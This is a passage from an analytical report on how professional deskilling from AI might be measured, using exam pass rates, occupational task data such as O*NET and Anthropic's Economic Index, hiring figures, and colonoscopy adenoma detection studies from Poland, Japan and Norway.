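The Step 2 CK pass rate has stayed at 98% or 99% since 2020 and would show much less. If scores follow a bell curve, a 3-point fall in everyone's score would raise the failure rate from 1.7% to 2.7%. A change in the pass mark can have as large an effect. USMLE raised the mark from 214 to 218 in July 2025, according to MedSchoolCoach's *Understanding Your USMLE Step 2 CK Score*, and on the same assumptions that alone would raise the failure rate from 0.8% to 1.7%.

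The Step 3 pass rate is the only medical series that has fallen since chatbots appeared. With more than 21,000 candidates a year, the fall from 98% to 96% is too large to be chance. Among graduates of foreign schools, the rate fell from 92% in 2023 to 88% in 2025. Either weaker candidates or a higher pass mark, which USMLE reviews periodically, would produce this pattern. Average scores would help to separate the two.

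**Nursing.** The NCLEX-RN, the nursing licensing exam, adapts to each candidate. After every answer, the computer re-estimates the candidate's ability and picks a question they have about a 50% chance of getting right. The exam usually stops once the computer can place the candidate above or below the pass mark with 95% confidence. The examiners have already placed every question on one scale of difficulty, so candidates who answer different questions still face the same standard. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN) publishes only pass rates.

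NCSBN's *2025 NCLEX Examination Statistics* (2026) covers three decades of exam results, including a natural experiment in how a new pass mark affects the pass rate. NCSBN raised the mark in April 2013, and the first-time pass rate fell from 90% in 2012 to 83% in 2013. The mark has not changed since.

The NCLEX pass rate rose from 80% in 2022 to 89% in 2023, the year NCSBN redesigned the exam to measure clinical judgment better. If ability follows a bell curve, that is equivalent to average ability rising by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. Recovery from the pandemic may explain some of the rise, but it is hard to believe that new nurses improved that much in a year. Critics said that the test had become easier and that educators were teaching to it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NCLEX pass rates dip in 2025*.

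By the same conversion, the fall from 91% in 2024 to 87% in 2025 is about 0.2 standard deviations, as large as the losses in some of the AI trials. With 193,000 candidates, the fall can't be chance. It also can't come from a growing number of foreign-trained candidates, who pass much less often, because the figure excludes them. In the first quarter of 2026 the rate was 86.8%, according to Kaplan's *NCLEX Pass Rates 2026*, compared with 88.4% a year earlier.

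This is the most suspicious movement in the four series. But NCSBN also recorded a rate of 87% in 2017, with the same pass mark and no chatbots, so the high rates of 2023 and 2024 may be what needs explaining. Pass rates by nursing school, matched with each school's use of AI, could help show whether AI played a part. A new test plan took effect in April 2026, which will complicate later comparisons.

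**Accountancy.** Fewer than half of candidates pass the financial accounting and reporting section of the CPA examination, so its pass rate is much more sensitive than the medical ones. A weaker source, Big 4 Accounting Firms' *Learn All About CPA Exam Pass Rates and Recent Scores*, gives a rate of about 45% for the first half of 2022. The American Institute of CPAs' *Learn more about CPA Exam scoring and pass rates* (2025) gives an official rate of 39.6% for 2024. The rate was back up to 43% in the first half of 2026, according to CPA Exam Guide's *CPA Exam News Round Up* (2026). The difference between the first halves of 2022 and 2026 is equivalent to only about 0.06 standard deviations.

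AICPA maintains that the examination is no harder or easier at some times than at others, and that a higher pass rate "simply means that candidates are better prepared". Equating may justify the first claim, but candidates can be better or worse prepared without any change in accountants' underlying ability. At the end of 2023, candidates rushed to take a business section before AICPA retired it, and the pass rate fell from 55% to 38% in one quarter, according to Efficient Learning's *CPA Exam Pass Rates*. A decline in accountants' ability is very unlikely to explain such a sudden drop.

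Journal of Accountancy's *CPA Evolution and the CPA Exam* explains that the 2024 redesign replaced that section with a choice of three specialist papers and changed who took the examination. Some accountants expected the financial reporting section to become easier because difficult material had moved to a specialist paper. NYSSCPA's *CPA Exam Pass Rates Raise Questions* (2025) reports one of them saying that the section instead had its lowest quarterly pass rate in at least 15 years. An analyst who saw only that quarter might have wrongly attributed the low pass rate to chatbots.

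### What an entry examination leaves out

Candidates revise for these examinations, often for months, so the scores measure what they know at their best, whereas pupils take PISA without preparing. A graduate who learned little during a degree may learn much of the missing material before the examination and forget it afterwards.

AI can also improve revision for the exam. A candidate might ask a chatbot to explain every practice question they got wrong, and in most of the trials described earlier, explanations and hints left later scores steady or raised them. The same candidate may have let the chatbot draft every memo at law school. MBE scores would reflect the benefit to revision but little of the harm to drafting, so a stable average is weak evidence that new lawyers can do as much unaided as their predecessors could.

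The examinations mainly test whether people can recall knowledge and apply it to a short written case, although simulated tasks make up half of most CPA sections. In medicine, by contrast, the USMLE programme suspended its clinical skills test in March 2020 and abolished it in January 2021. Working with AI may erode different abilities, such as noticing that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests, or that a contract lacks a clause nobody mentioned. It may also erode them ten years after people qualify, when they no longer take these exams.

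### Retesting practising doctors

Detecting deskilling requires testing the same professionals repeatedly. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies specialists in adult medicine, already does this. Its Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment spreads questions over five years, and doctors answer them at home. According to Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM*, about 80% of ABIM-certified doctors choose it over the traditional exam, which is taken every ten years. ABIM says nearly 90,000 doctors take part.

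With repeated scores for that many people, researchers could compare each doctor's scores with their earlier ones, which no school test or licensing examination allows. Individual scores are noisy, but averages over thousands of doctors would be precise.

The assessment is difficult to use for this purpose because it is open book. ABIM's code of conduct permits the written and electronic resources that doctors use in everyday practice. ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026) states that doctors may not consult another person or copy full questions and answer choices anywhere, including into an AI engine. Doctors may apparently still ask a medical chatbot, in their own words, about a drug interaction that a question covers.

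The scores therefore measure performance with assistance, so better tools could hide a loss of knowledge. The ban on copying questions protects ABIM's copyright and keeps questions from spreading, but it depends on the honesty of people answering at home.

ABIM may be able to use its existing records to measure something closer to unassisted performance. Doctors answer most questions in less than two minutes, according to MDedge's *Using ABIM's Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA) to your advantage*. Some answers presumably come too quickly for the doctor to have looked anything up. If the share of quick, correct answers fell over the years on questions of equal difficulty, doctors would either know less from memory or look things up more often. A few closed-book questions at a test centre would show which explanation was right. The ten-year examination is a poor substitute because it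 is too infrequent and the minority of doctors who choose it may differ from the rest.

### The gap between coursework and exam marks

At universities, the gap between students' essay marks and supervised exam marks could change much sooner. A course with both gives each student one mark for work done with whatever help they could find and another for work done alone. If AI raises essay marks and lowers exam marks, the gap widens within a single term.

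The study of the Chinese county tracked this gap among school pupils. On its figures, a pupil who used to get 70 marks on both homework and closed-book exams would get about 83 on homework and 56 on exams six months after starting to use AI. The gap also widened in the Turkish trial, where pupils using the ordinary chatbot weren't cheating, because the researchers had given it to them. Neither study followed university students, who write longer assignments and whose coursework usually counts towards a degree.

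A wider gap has at least three possible causes, and made-up marks for one course show how alike they can look:

| | Coursework | Exam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before chatbots | 65 | 60 | 5 |
| Students cheat on coursework but learn as much as before | 71 | 60 | 11 |
| Lecturers mark coursework more generously | 71 | 60 | 11 |
| Students learn less, and AI keeps their coursework at the old standard | 65 | 54 | 11 |

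Only the last row involves a loss of skill, which shows in the exam mark. But lecturers write new exam papers every year and rarely equate them, so a fall from 60 to 54 could just be due to a harder paper. Universities could do basic equating by keeping a few exam questions secret and reusing them each year.

Cheating and generous marking can raise average coursework marks by the same amount, but they should affect individual students differently. If lecturers add 6 marks to everyone's essay, the students who write the best essays still tend to do best in the exam. If a chatbot writes many of the essays, weak students hand in good ones, and coursework marks predict exam marks less accurately. A falling correlation between the two suggests that students are submitting AI-written work, whether or not it is permitted. Universities could check for generous marking by having lecturers mark a mix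 of recent essays and essays from 2019 without knowing the dates.

The gap can be measured precisely enough to be useful. If the difference between a student's two marks has a standard deviation of 12, the minimum detectable change is 3.4 marks for a course with 200 students a year and about 0.5 for a university that pools 10,000 students. Pooling works only while courses keep the same format. A department that moves its essays into the exam hall because of chatbots may test its students better, but it loses the coursework marks needed for the comparison, and the departments most worried about AI are likely to make this change first.

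## Occupational task data: what jobs require and what AI takes over

Few people take a supervised exam after they qualify, but governments keep collecting detailed data about their jobs. The main American source is O\*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a federal database of the tasks and skills involved in 923 occupations. O\*NET, job advertisements and surveys that ask workers which skills they use can show which tasks AI is taking over, and therefore which skills people are likely to stop practising. They can't show skill erosion itself, because they don't measure how well anyone does the job. Hiring figures are also an indirect warning sign, because employers in the most affected fields are hiring fewer beginners.

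### Where the ratings come from

For each occupation, O\*NET lists the main tasks and rates dozens of skills and abilities by importance (1 to 5) and by the level the job needs (0 to 7). Analysts filled in the first version, and surveys of workers and occupational experts have updated it since, according to QualityInfo's *Data Sources and Limitations for Occupational Skills*. Workers mostly answer questions about their tasks, knowledge and working conditions, and trained analysts have traditionally used those answers to rate the skills.

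O\*NET finds the workers it surveys through their employers. O\*NET's *Supporting Statement Part B* (2018) explains that the program approaches only the kinds of workplace that employ most of an occupation's workers, because asking hospitals about their few bricklayers had annoyed them. O\*NET publishes one set of national ratings for each occupation, so firms where AI drafts every document are averaged together with firms that ban it.

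The ratings are also old. Each main annual O\*NET release from 2020 to 2025 refreshed the skill ratings of only 78 to 101 occupations, according to the release notes in *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*. At that pace, a full round takes about ten years. The August 2026 release was larger, with new skill ratings for 157 occupations. O\*NET counts all 923 occupations as updated in 2025, but that count includes updates as small as a new job title. O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that 912 occupations have data from workers and experts.

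The four main releases since ChatGPT appeared have updated at most 426 occupations, and fewer if any were updated twice. That is less than half of the total, so the typical skill rating is more than four years old, and the answers it is based on are older.

Differences between two editions can also reflect changes in method rather than in the work itself. In 2021 O\*NET reworded 89 of the descriptions that tell raters what a given level of a skill or ability means. In 2024 it raised from 10% to 25% the share of workers who must call a task relevant for the task to stay on an occupation's list. That change affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations that weren't otherwise due for an update. O\*NET also now uses AI as a source, and in one recent release AI and experts together produced new ratings of work styles, such as dependability, for 891 occupations.

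### Why a skill rating can't show a loss of skill

Even a fresh and perfectly consistent rating would measure the wrong thing. Suppose that O\*NET rates the writing that technical writers need at level 5, and that these writers average 70 marks when they write a manual without AI. These made-up figures show two ways in which AI could change their work:

| | Rated level of writing | Writers' average mark without AI |
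|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5 | 70 |
| AI writes the manuals, and writers only check the layout | 3.5 | 70 |
| AI drafts the manuals, and writers remain responsible for the text | 5 | 55 |

In the second row, the job has become easier, but workers are as able as before, at least for now. An analyst who treated the rating as a measure of skill would report a loss that hasn't happened. In the third row, the writers haven't drafted a manual alone in years, but the rating holds steady because employers expect the same manuals as before, so the analyst would miss the loss of skill.

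### Braverman's deskilling

The second row is close to what sociologists usually mean by deskilling. That meaning comes from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), which argued that managers redesign work to make it cheaper and easier to control. In his account, managers study how skilled workers do a job, move the planning into an office, and divide the rest into simple operations that less skilled people can do for lower pay.

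One of Braverman's examples is the machine tool that follows a program. A machinist used to read the drawing, choose the order of cuts and set the speeds. With the new machines, a programmer made those decisions in advance, and the operator could be someone who loaded the metal and watched.

The machinist who lost that job still had all the skills for it the next day. In Braverman's account, the main loss comes later, when new workers enter a trade that no longer teaches them the whole craft. Personal deskilling can happen without a redesign. A lawyer whose duties haven't changed in ten years can gradually lose the ability to draft contracts by choosing to let a chatbot do it.

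Critics replied that Braverman paid too little attention to the skilled jobs that technology creates, and to employers who give their workers more discretion. But Braverman's warning about official statistics still applies. The US census classed machine operators as semi-skilled and most labourers as unskilled, so when truck drivers replaced the drivers of horse-drawn wagons, the workforce appeared to become more skilled. Braverman also doubted that years of schooling were a good measure of the skill a job takes, a doubt that applies to some of the newest research on AI.

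### How researchers score exposure to AI

O\*NET's task lists are more useful than its skill ratings, because researchers can assess which tasks AI could do. The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had both people and GPT-4 judge whether access to a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering the quality of the work. In one version of the score, a task counts as 1 if a chatbot alone would be enough, 0.5 if the chatbot would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which three count as 1, four as 0.5 and three as 0, scores (3 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

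The score reflects judges' opinions of what AI could do, based on the models of 2023, and models have improved a great deal since. It doesn't measure whether anyone uses them. Two occupations with a score of 0.5 could differ completely in their use of AI if one handles confidential records and its employers forbid chatbots. The list of occupations is also limited because it dates from 2019, and Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* notes that conventional data struggle to capture jobs created by new technologies.

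AI companies can observe use directly. Anthropic (2026), which makes the chatbot Claude, matches anonymised conversations to the O\*NET tasks they most resemble and publishes the results as its Economic Index. Its January 2026 report found more than 3,000 work tasks in conversations from November 2025, but the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations. Correcting software errors alone accounted for 6%. Across all editions of the index, 49% of occupations had seen AI used in at least a quarter of their tasks, compared with 36% in earlier work.

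Counting tasks can mislead, because some fill most of the day and others come up once a month. Anthropic therefore also estimates "effective AI coverage", the share of a worker's day that Claude could complete successfully. It multiplies each task's share of working time by Claude's success rate and adds up the results. For example, a data entry clerk might spend 60% of the day copying data from documents, where Claude succeeds 80% of the time, and 10% on a second covered task, where it succeeds 50% of the time. Effective coverage is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 53%, although AI covers only two of the clerk's nine tasks.

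Those shares are invented, but data entry workers do have one of the highest effective coverage figures, with only two of their nine tasks covered. Radiologists also move up when tasks are weighted by time, because interpreting images and writing reports take most of their time. Microbiologists move down because Claude covers half of their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes up most of their day. Time is the better basis for studying skill erosion, since the concern is how much practice a person would lose.

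The index also records how people use Claude. In "directive" conversations, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. In the trials described earlier, asking for answers was associated with worse later results, so the directive share may be a better guide to risk than total use. It rose from 27% of conversations in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Anthropic suggests that new product features may have caused part of the shift back towards collaboration. Because the share can change this much in three months, exposure figures should be reported with their dates.

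These figures classify conversations with Claude by task, so they aren't a reliable record of what people do at work. A conversation about a scan matches a radiologist's task whether a radiologist, a student or a worried patient started it. Claude also rates its own success from the transcript alone, with no check on whether the answer later proved correct. Anthropic acknowledges that when a conversation matches a teacher's task of giving a lecture, it's unclear how much less lecturing the teacher does. The data also cover only one company's products, and the methods keep changing. The June 2026 edition introduced a new classifier and a higher sampling rate. It also included the first results from a survey of users, which could help show what happens outside the chat window.

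### What is left of a job without the tasks AI covers

The January report also examines what would remain of each job if AI took over every task it already appears in. O\*NET does not measure the education that a single task requires, so Anthropic trained a model to predict it, using the wording of tasks and the schooling typical of each occupation. The model can identify tasks that require more education than the job as a whole. Legal secretaries, for example, need about 12 years of schooling, but the model predicts 17.7 years for their task of searching legal publications for relevant laws and decisions, because that task resembles the work of lawyers and paralegals.

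The average task in the US economy requires 13.2 years of schooling on this measure, and the average task that appears in Claude conversations requires 14.4. Removing the second group therefore lowers the average of what remains. If those tasks made up 40% of all work, for example, the rest would average 12.4 years. Anthropic calls this a net deskilling effect, which is deskilling in Braverman's sense. The direction depends on the job:

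| Occupation | Tasks AI covers, with years of schooling | Tasks that remain | Average schooling of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical writers | Analysing developments in a field (18.7), reviewing published material (16.4) | Drawing sketches (13.6), observing production (13.5) | Falls |
| Travel agents | Planning and selling tours (13.5), working out costs (13.4) | Issuing tickets (12.0), collecting payment (11.5) | Falls |
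| Real estate managers | Keeping sales records (12.8), comparing rents with the market (12.6) | Securing loans, negotiating with architects, meeting boards | Rises |

Several teaching jobs also fall on the schooling measure, because AI covers grading, advising students, writing grant applications and research, but can't teach a class in person. This is a good reason to distrust schooling as a measure of skill, since a job made up only of classroom teaching isn't easy. Anthropic raises a similar problem with electricians, whose wiring tasks rank low on schooling but would count as highly expert in the framework of the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson.

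The analysis assumes that people stop doing the tasks AI covers, so it isn't a forecast. Anthropic also warns that the pattern reflects current use of Claude, which will shift as models gain abilities and people find new uses for them. Its coverage analysis includes any task that appears in more than 15 of the million conversations sampled, so some of the most demanding tasks could count as covered when almost everyone still does them without AI. Claude also fails more often on complex tasks, so experts may spend more time checking its work, which would make their knowledge more valuable.

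The tasks workers hand over to AI matter more for detecting individual skill loss than the tasks they keep. If technical writers hand over the analysis of new developments, they will stop practising it, so that is the skill to test without AI.

### Asking workers and reading job adverts

Some surveys ask workers about the skills they use. Britain's Skills and Employment Survey, which has run at intervals since the 1980s, asks what qualifications someone would now need to get the respondent's job, how long it takes to learn to do it well, and how important activities such as writing long documents are. The European skills and jobs survey, run by the EU's vocational training agency, Cedefop, asks similar questions in many countries. Its first two rounds, in 2014 and 2021, came before public chatbots, so they can serve only as a baseline.

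These surveys have an advantage over O\*NET because they collect answers from individuals, so researchers can check whether people with certain kinds of work report using a skill less than others in the same occupation. A fall in how often people write or calculate would be a sign of lost practice that should appear before test scores drop.

But the usual questions were designed for workers who did each task themselves. A policy officer could correctly have called writing long reports "essential" in 2017, when she wrote them herself, and could correctly say the same now that a chatbot produces the first draft. To be useful here, the question would have to distinguish writing with AI from writing without it. Workers are also poor judges of their own decline. The pupils in the Turkish trial who had learned less did not believe they had.

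Job adverts reflect changes much sooner, since they appear every day, and O\*NET already uses them to update the software that each occupation requires. But they record what employers hope to find, which depends on who is looking for work. Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn found that during the recession of 2007–09, employers in the hardest-hit American cities raised their education and experience requirements more than employers elsewhere. Applicants hadn't suddenly become more skilled, and the jobs themselves may not have changed. A growing demand for "critical thinking" in adverts could mean that AI has taken over the routine work, that employers can be choosier, or that employers are using the same chatbot to write their adverts.

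### Fewer beginners

Job adverts and payroll data are better evidence about who gets the chance to learn. Patrick Harker, a Wharton professor and former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026) that entry-level jobs have doubled as training. A junior analyst who spends two years cleaning up spreadsheets does useful work for the firm and learns to spot wrong numbers. If AI does that work, the firm loses its reason to pay for those two years.

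According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, finds 31.9 million white-collar jobs in the United States, about 1.5 million fewer than growth in 2005–19 would have predicted. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the 1.5 million shortfall to employers hiring fewer people, not to layoffs.

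The entry-level share of job postings, the figure most closely related to training, shows a smaller change. In industries that use AI widely, this share was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the whole economy hardly moved. If entry-level jobs had averaged 20% of postings, an 8% fall would bring them to 18.4%. The decline is modest, and the period used for the average began during a hiring boom.

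The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic-era hiring may explain part of the missing 1.5 million. The number also depends on extending the 2005–19 trend, and a somewhat flatter trend would remove much of the gap.

Payroll records give stronger evidence that AI affects employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations with high AI exposure fell by 16% relative to less exposed work, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The analysis controls for shocks that hit a whole firm, which addresses much of the concern that interest rates explain the decline, and the result holds when technology companies are excluded. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI automates tasks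 rather than helps people do them. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports a similar pattern for recent graduates, especially in computer science.

Fewer junior jobs mean fewer people in training, which is a different problem from worse training. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 beginners a year and half become experts after ten years. If it starts hiring 16% fewer, it will gain 420 experts a year instead of 500, beginning a decade later. A count of experts would eventually show the shortfall, but their average skill could rise if employers turn away the weakest applicants first.

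Hiring figures also don't measure how much the 840 who get in learn on the job. Some of the 160 who don't get in will learn the same skills in another job or in longer training. The figures are best used as an early warning, available within weeks or months, of a possible shortage that no test of skill could detect for years.

### Putting the task data to use

Exposure scores can help researchers choose whom to test and on what. They also supply a measure of AI exposure, which most tests of skill lack. Researchers could test radiologists on reading scans without software, and technical writers on analysing a new development in their field. Low-scoring occupations, such as bricklaying, make a useful comparison group.

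Exposure scores should come from an old task list. When AI takes over a task completely, workers stop reporting it as part of their job, and once fewer than 25% of them call it relevant, O\*NET drops it. A score built from the new list would then fall, and the occupation that AI had changed most could appear barely affected. O\*NET's slow updates help here because they leave a record of what many jobs involved before chatbots.

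Occupational task data also don't show who uses AI for which task, and for now the most detailed public data on that come from companies that sell AI. O\*NET already asks workers in its questionnaires how often they do each task, and it could fill part of this gap by also asking whether they use AI for it. According to NCDA (2026), the American association for career advisers, the US government requested comments on modernising O\*NET in June 2026. The comment period closed on 10 August.

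## Colonoscopy registries: detection rates with and without AI

Clinics that perform colonoscopies already record how often each doctor finds a precancerous growth, which is close to a running test of skill. Where AI is used in only some procedures, they can calculate this rate separately for those done without it. In the Polish study mentioned earlier, the rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points within about three months of AI's introduction, though a change in the patients may explain part of the fall. Studies in Japan and Norway found no decline. A true loss of 2 to 5 points among experienced doctors would fit both the Polish and the Norwegian results, but confirming or ruling it out would take thousands more procedures without AI.

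### What the detection rate measures

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. Some growths on the lining are adenomas, which the doctor removes because they can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. A doctor who finds three adenomas in one patient and none in the next three patients has an ADR of 25%.

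Patients whose doctors have high adenoma detection rates (ADRs) are less likely to develop or die of bowel cancer after a colonoscopy. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (Henry and East, 2026) suggests that this is because the rate reflects how carefully and completely a doctor inspects the lining. A doctor who looks behind every fold will find more harmless adenomas and also more of the dangerous ones. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single colonoscopy misses about 26% of adenomas and 9% of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer.

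The adenoma detection rate (ADR) does well on several of the five tests for a statistic. It measures doctors' work on real patients, and clinics calculate it for each doctor as part of routine quality control. The laboratory results also arrive soon after the procedure.

The main weakness of the adenoma detection rate (ADR) is that it depends on the patients. In the Polish data, doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. US veterans' hospitals, whose patients are mostly men, have an average ADR of about 51%, roughly twice the overall Polish rate. Differences in ADR between two clinics are therefore weak evidence of differences in skill. It is more useful to compare the same doctors' results at different times, with similar patients.

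The AI systems in these studies draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like a growth. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises 44 randomised trials in which the average adenoma detection rate (ADR) was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without. Because AI raises the detection rate, it can hide a loss of skill, so only procedures done without AI can reveal one.

### The Polish study

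Four Polish clinics taking part in ACCEPT, a randomised trial of AI in bowel cancer screening, installed the AI software between 25 November and 14 December 2021. The software was then automatically on for some days and off for others, following a random schedule, so doctors didn't choose which patients had AI.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared ordinary diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly the three months before clinics installed AI with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after installation to give doctors time to adjust. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years of experience.

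The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

The rate fell in all four clinics, but not by similar amounts. The later figures here follow from the totals in the paper:

| Clinic | ADR before AI | ADR without AI, after its introduction | Change in points |
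|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That may explain why rates fell more at some clinics than at others, but not why the average fell, since nobody had picked the four clinics for their high rates.

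The fall was also concentrated among a few doctors. The five women's combined detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance. The women did about a quarter of the procedures but accounted for nearly two thirds of the overall fall. There is no obvious reason why AI would affect women more, so the result may depend heavily on a few individual doctors or the patients they happened to see.

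Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per procedure before AI and 0.063 afterwards. This is only mildly reassuring, because doctors found so few that the study could have missed a drop of nearly half in this rate.

### What else could explain the fall

The most serious alternative explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic procedures in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. So about 42% of the patients in the second period might not have had a colonoscopy that winter if screening had continued.

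If the other half resembled the earlier patients, an ADR of about 16% among these extra patients would account for the whole fall. That is low, but similar to the rate among patients under 60. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas. These differences roughly cancel out, so the adjustment changed little. It couldn't correct for differences the clinics hadn't recorded, and they hadn't recorded the reason for the colonoscopy in 37% of cases.

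The results with AI also suggest that the patients differed between the two periods. On days with AI in the second period, the ADR was 25.3%, lower than the same doctors had achieved before they had any AI. If AI raised that earlier rate by about a fifth, as in the pooled trials, the ADR should have been around 34%. Patients with fewer adenomas would lower the rate both with and without AI, as happened here. But careless inspection could do the same, because the software can only mark what the camera shows.

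A heavier workload could lower detection rates, because doctors who rush find less. The number of diagnostic procedures nearly doubled, but screening procedures stopped, so it isn't clear that doctors were busier overall. The best check would be withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the colon lining, but the study has no data on it.

The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter, when the Omicron wave of Covid reached Poland and may have changed who came in for colonoscopies. The study did not check this by comparing the results with the same months of the previous year or with similar clinics without AI.

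The study included too few procedures to reliably detect a fall of less than 6.4 points. If the true fall was 3 points, the study had about a one-in-four chance of producing a significant result, and any significant result would have shown a fall of at least 4.5 points. The estimated fall of 6 points could therefore easily be too high. Three months is also too short to show whether the detection rate kept falling or recovered.

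The change happened so quickly that the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. By the end of the study, they had done an average of only about 40 of the counted procedures each with AI, after decades without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would still harm patients, but it resembles the loss of effort in the fractions experiments more than a skill fading through lack of practice, and it might be easier to reverse.

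The Polish researchers described their study as "hypothesis-generating" in their reply to critics, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. That description seems right, because the study gives good evidence that detection fell in these clinics but much weaker evidence that AI was the cause.

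### Three years in a Japanese hospital

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a single hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of its endoscopy rooms had AI, and the hospital divided patients equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers excluded about 70% of the 18,962 patients, for reasons such as known growths or an inexperienced doctor. They then matched patients with similar characteristics, which left 2,356 each with and without AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53.

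The researchers tracked performance with a cumulative sum, a running score that goes up when a doctor finds an adenoma and down when the doctor doesn't. In a simple version with a target of 25%, each success adds 0.75 and each failure subtracts 0.25. A doctor who finds adenomas in 25% of patients has a level score, while a doctor who finds them in 30% gains 5 points for every 100 patients. If a doctor is losing skill, the score levels off and then falls.

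No such decline appeared in the procedures without AI. Doctors whose ADR had been at least 25% before the hospital introduced AI kept improving, and those who started below 25% showed no significant change. Regression to the mean would have lowered the first group's ADR, so the measured increase slightly understates their improvement.

Three years is a much better test of lasting effects than three months, but doctors also gain ordinary experience in that time. Without a comparison group that never used AI, the study can't show whether its doctors would have improved faster on their own. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial published with the study, welcomes the result but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

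### Removing the AI in Norway

The Norwegian trial was designed to test for this kind of loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three clinics before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed. Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase, and together they did 5,013 between November 2021 and June 2025.

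The data came from Gastronet, Norway's national registry of endoscopy quality. Gastronet records the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more. It uses this measure instead of ADR. Doctors estimate the size by comparing the polyp with an instrument, so the figure is available without waiting for laboratory results. The measure excludes polyps under 5 millimetres but includes serrated polyps, which can also lead to cancer and which the Polish study left out.

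| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Their detection rate also appeared to stay higher afterwards, but mostly because three of the doctors with lower rates did only 14 to 25 procedures each in the last phase and so counted for less in the average. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as before AI. These doctors had also been gaining experience for well over a year, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

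The experienced doctors are the better comparison with Poland. Their detection rate was 1.1 points lower after AI than before; it fell for three of the six and rose for the other three. The 95% interval, which ignores differences between doctors, runs from a loss of 4.9 points to a gain of 2.7. The trial could reliably detect a loss of about 5.4 points in this group, so its finding of no deskilling is good evidence against a lasting loss as large as the Polish one, but not against a loss of 2 or 3 points.

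### Why the studies may disagree

Chance could account for a good part of the gap between the Polish and Norwegian results. The Polish interval covers losses from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the Norwegian interval for experienced doctors covers losses up to 4.9 points. This overlap is only a rough guide, because the two studies measured different things.

Timing is another possible reason. The Polish doctors were working with AI on some days and without it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may disappear after doctors stop using AI. In an experiment that Zhou describes, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. A habit like that could carry over to the next day and fade within weeks. But the Japanese doctors also worked in rooms with and without AI throughout the study, and their unassisted detection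 did not decline.

The Polish doctors may have become worse at finding only the smallest adenomas, which would be consistent with their unchanged count of advanced ones. If so, a registry that records only growths of 5 millimetres or more would not have shown most of the decline.

Finally, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on AI enough to lose any skill, since doctors who ignore a tool keep practising without it. Their detection rate didn't rise while they had AI, and Pedersen and colleagues think they may have been reluctant to use it. Some doctors found its sound particularly disturbing.

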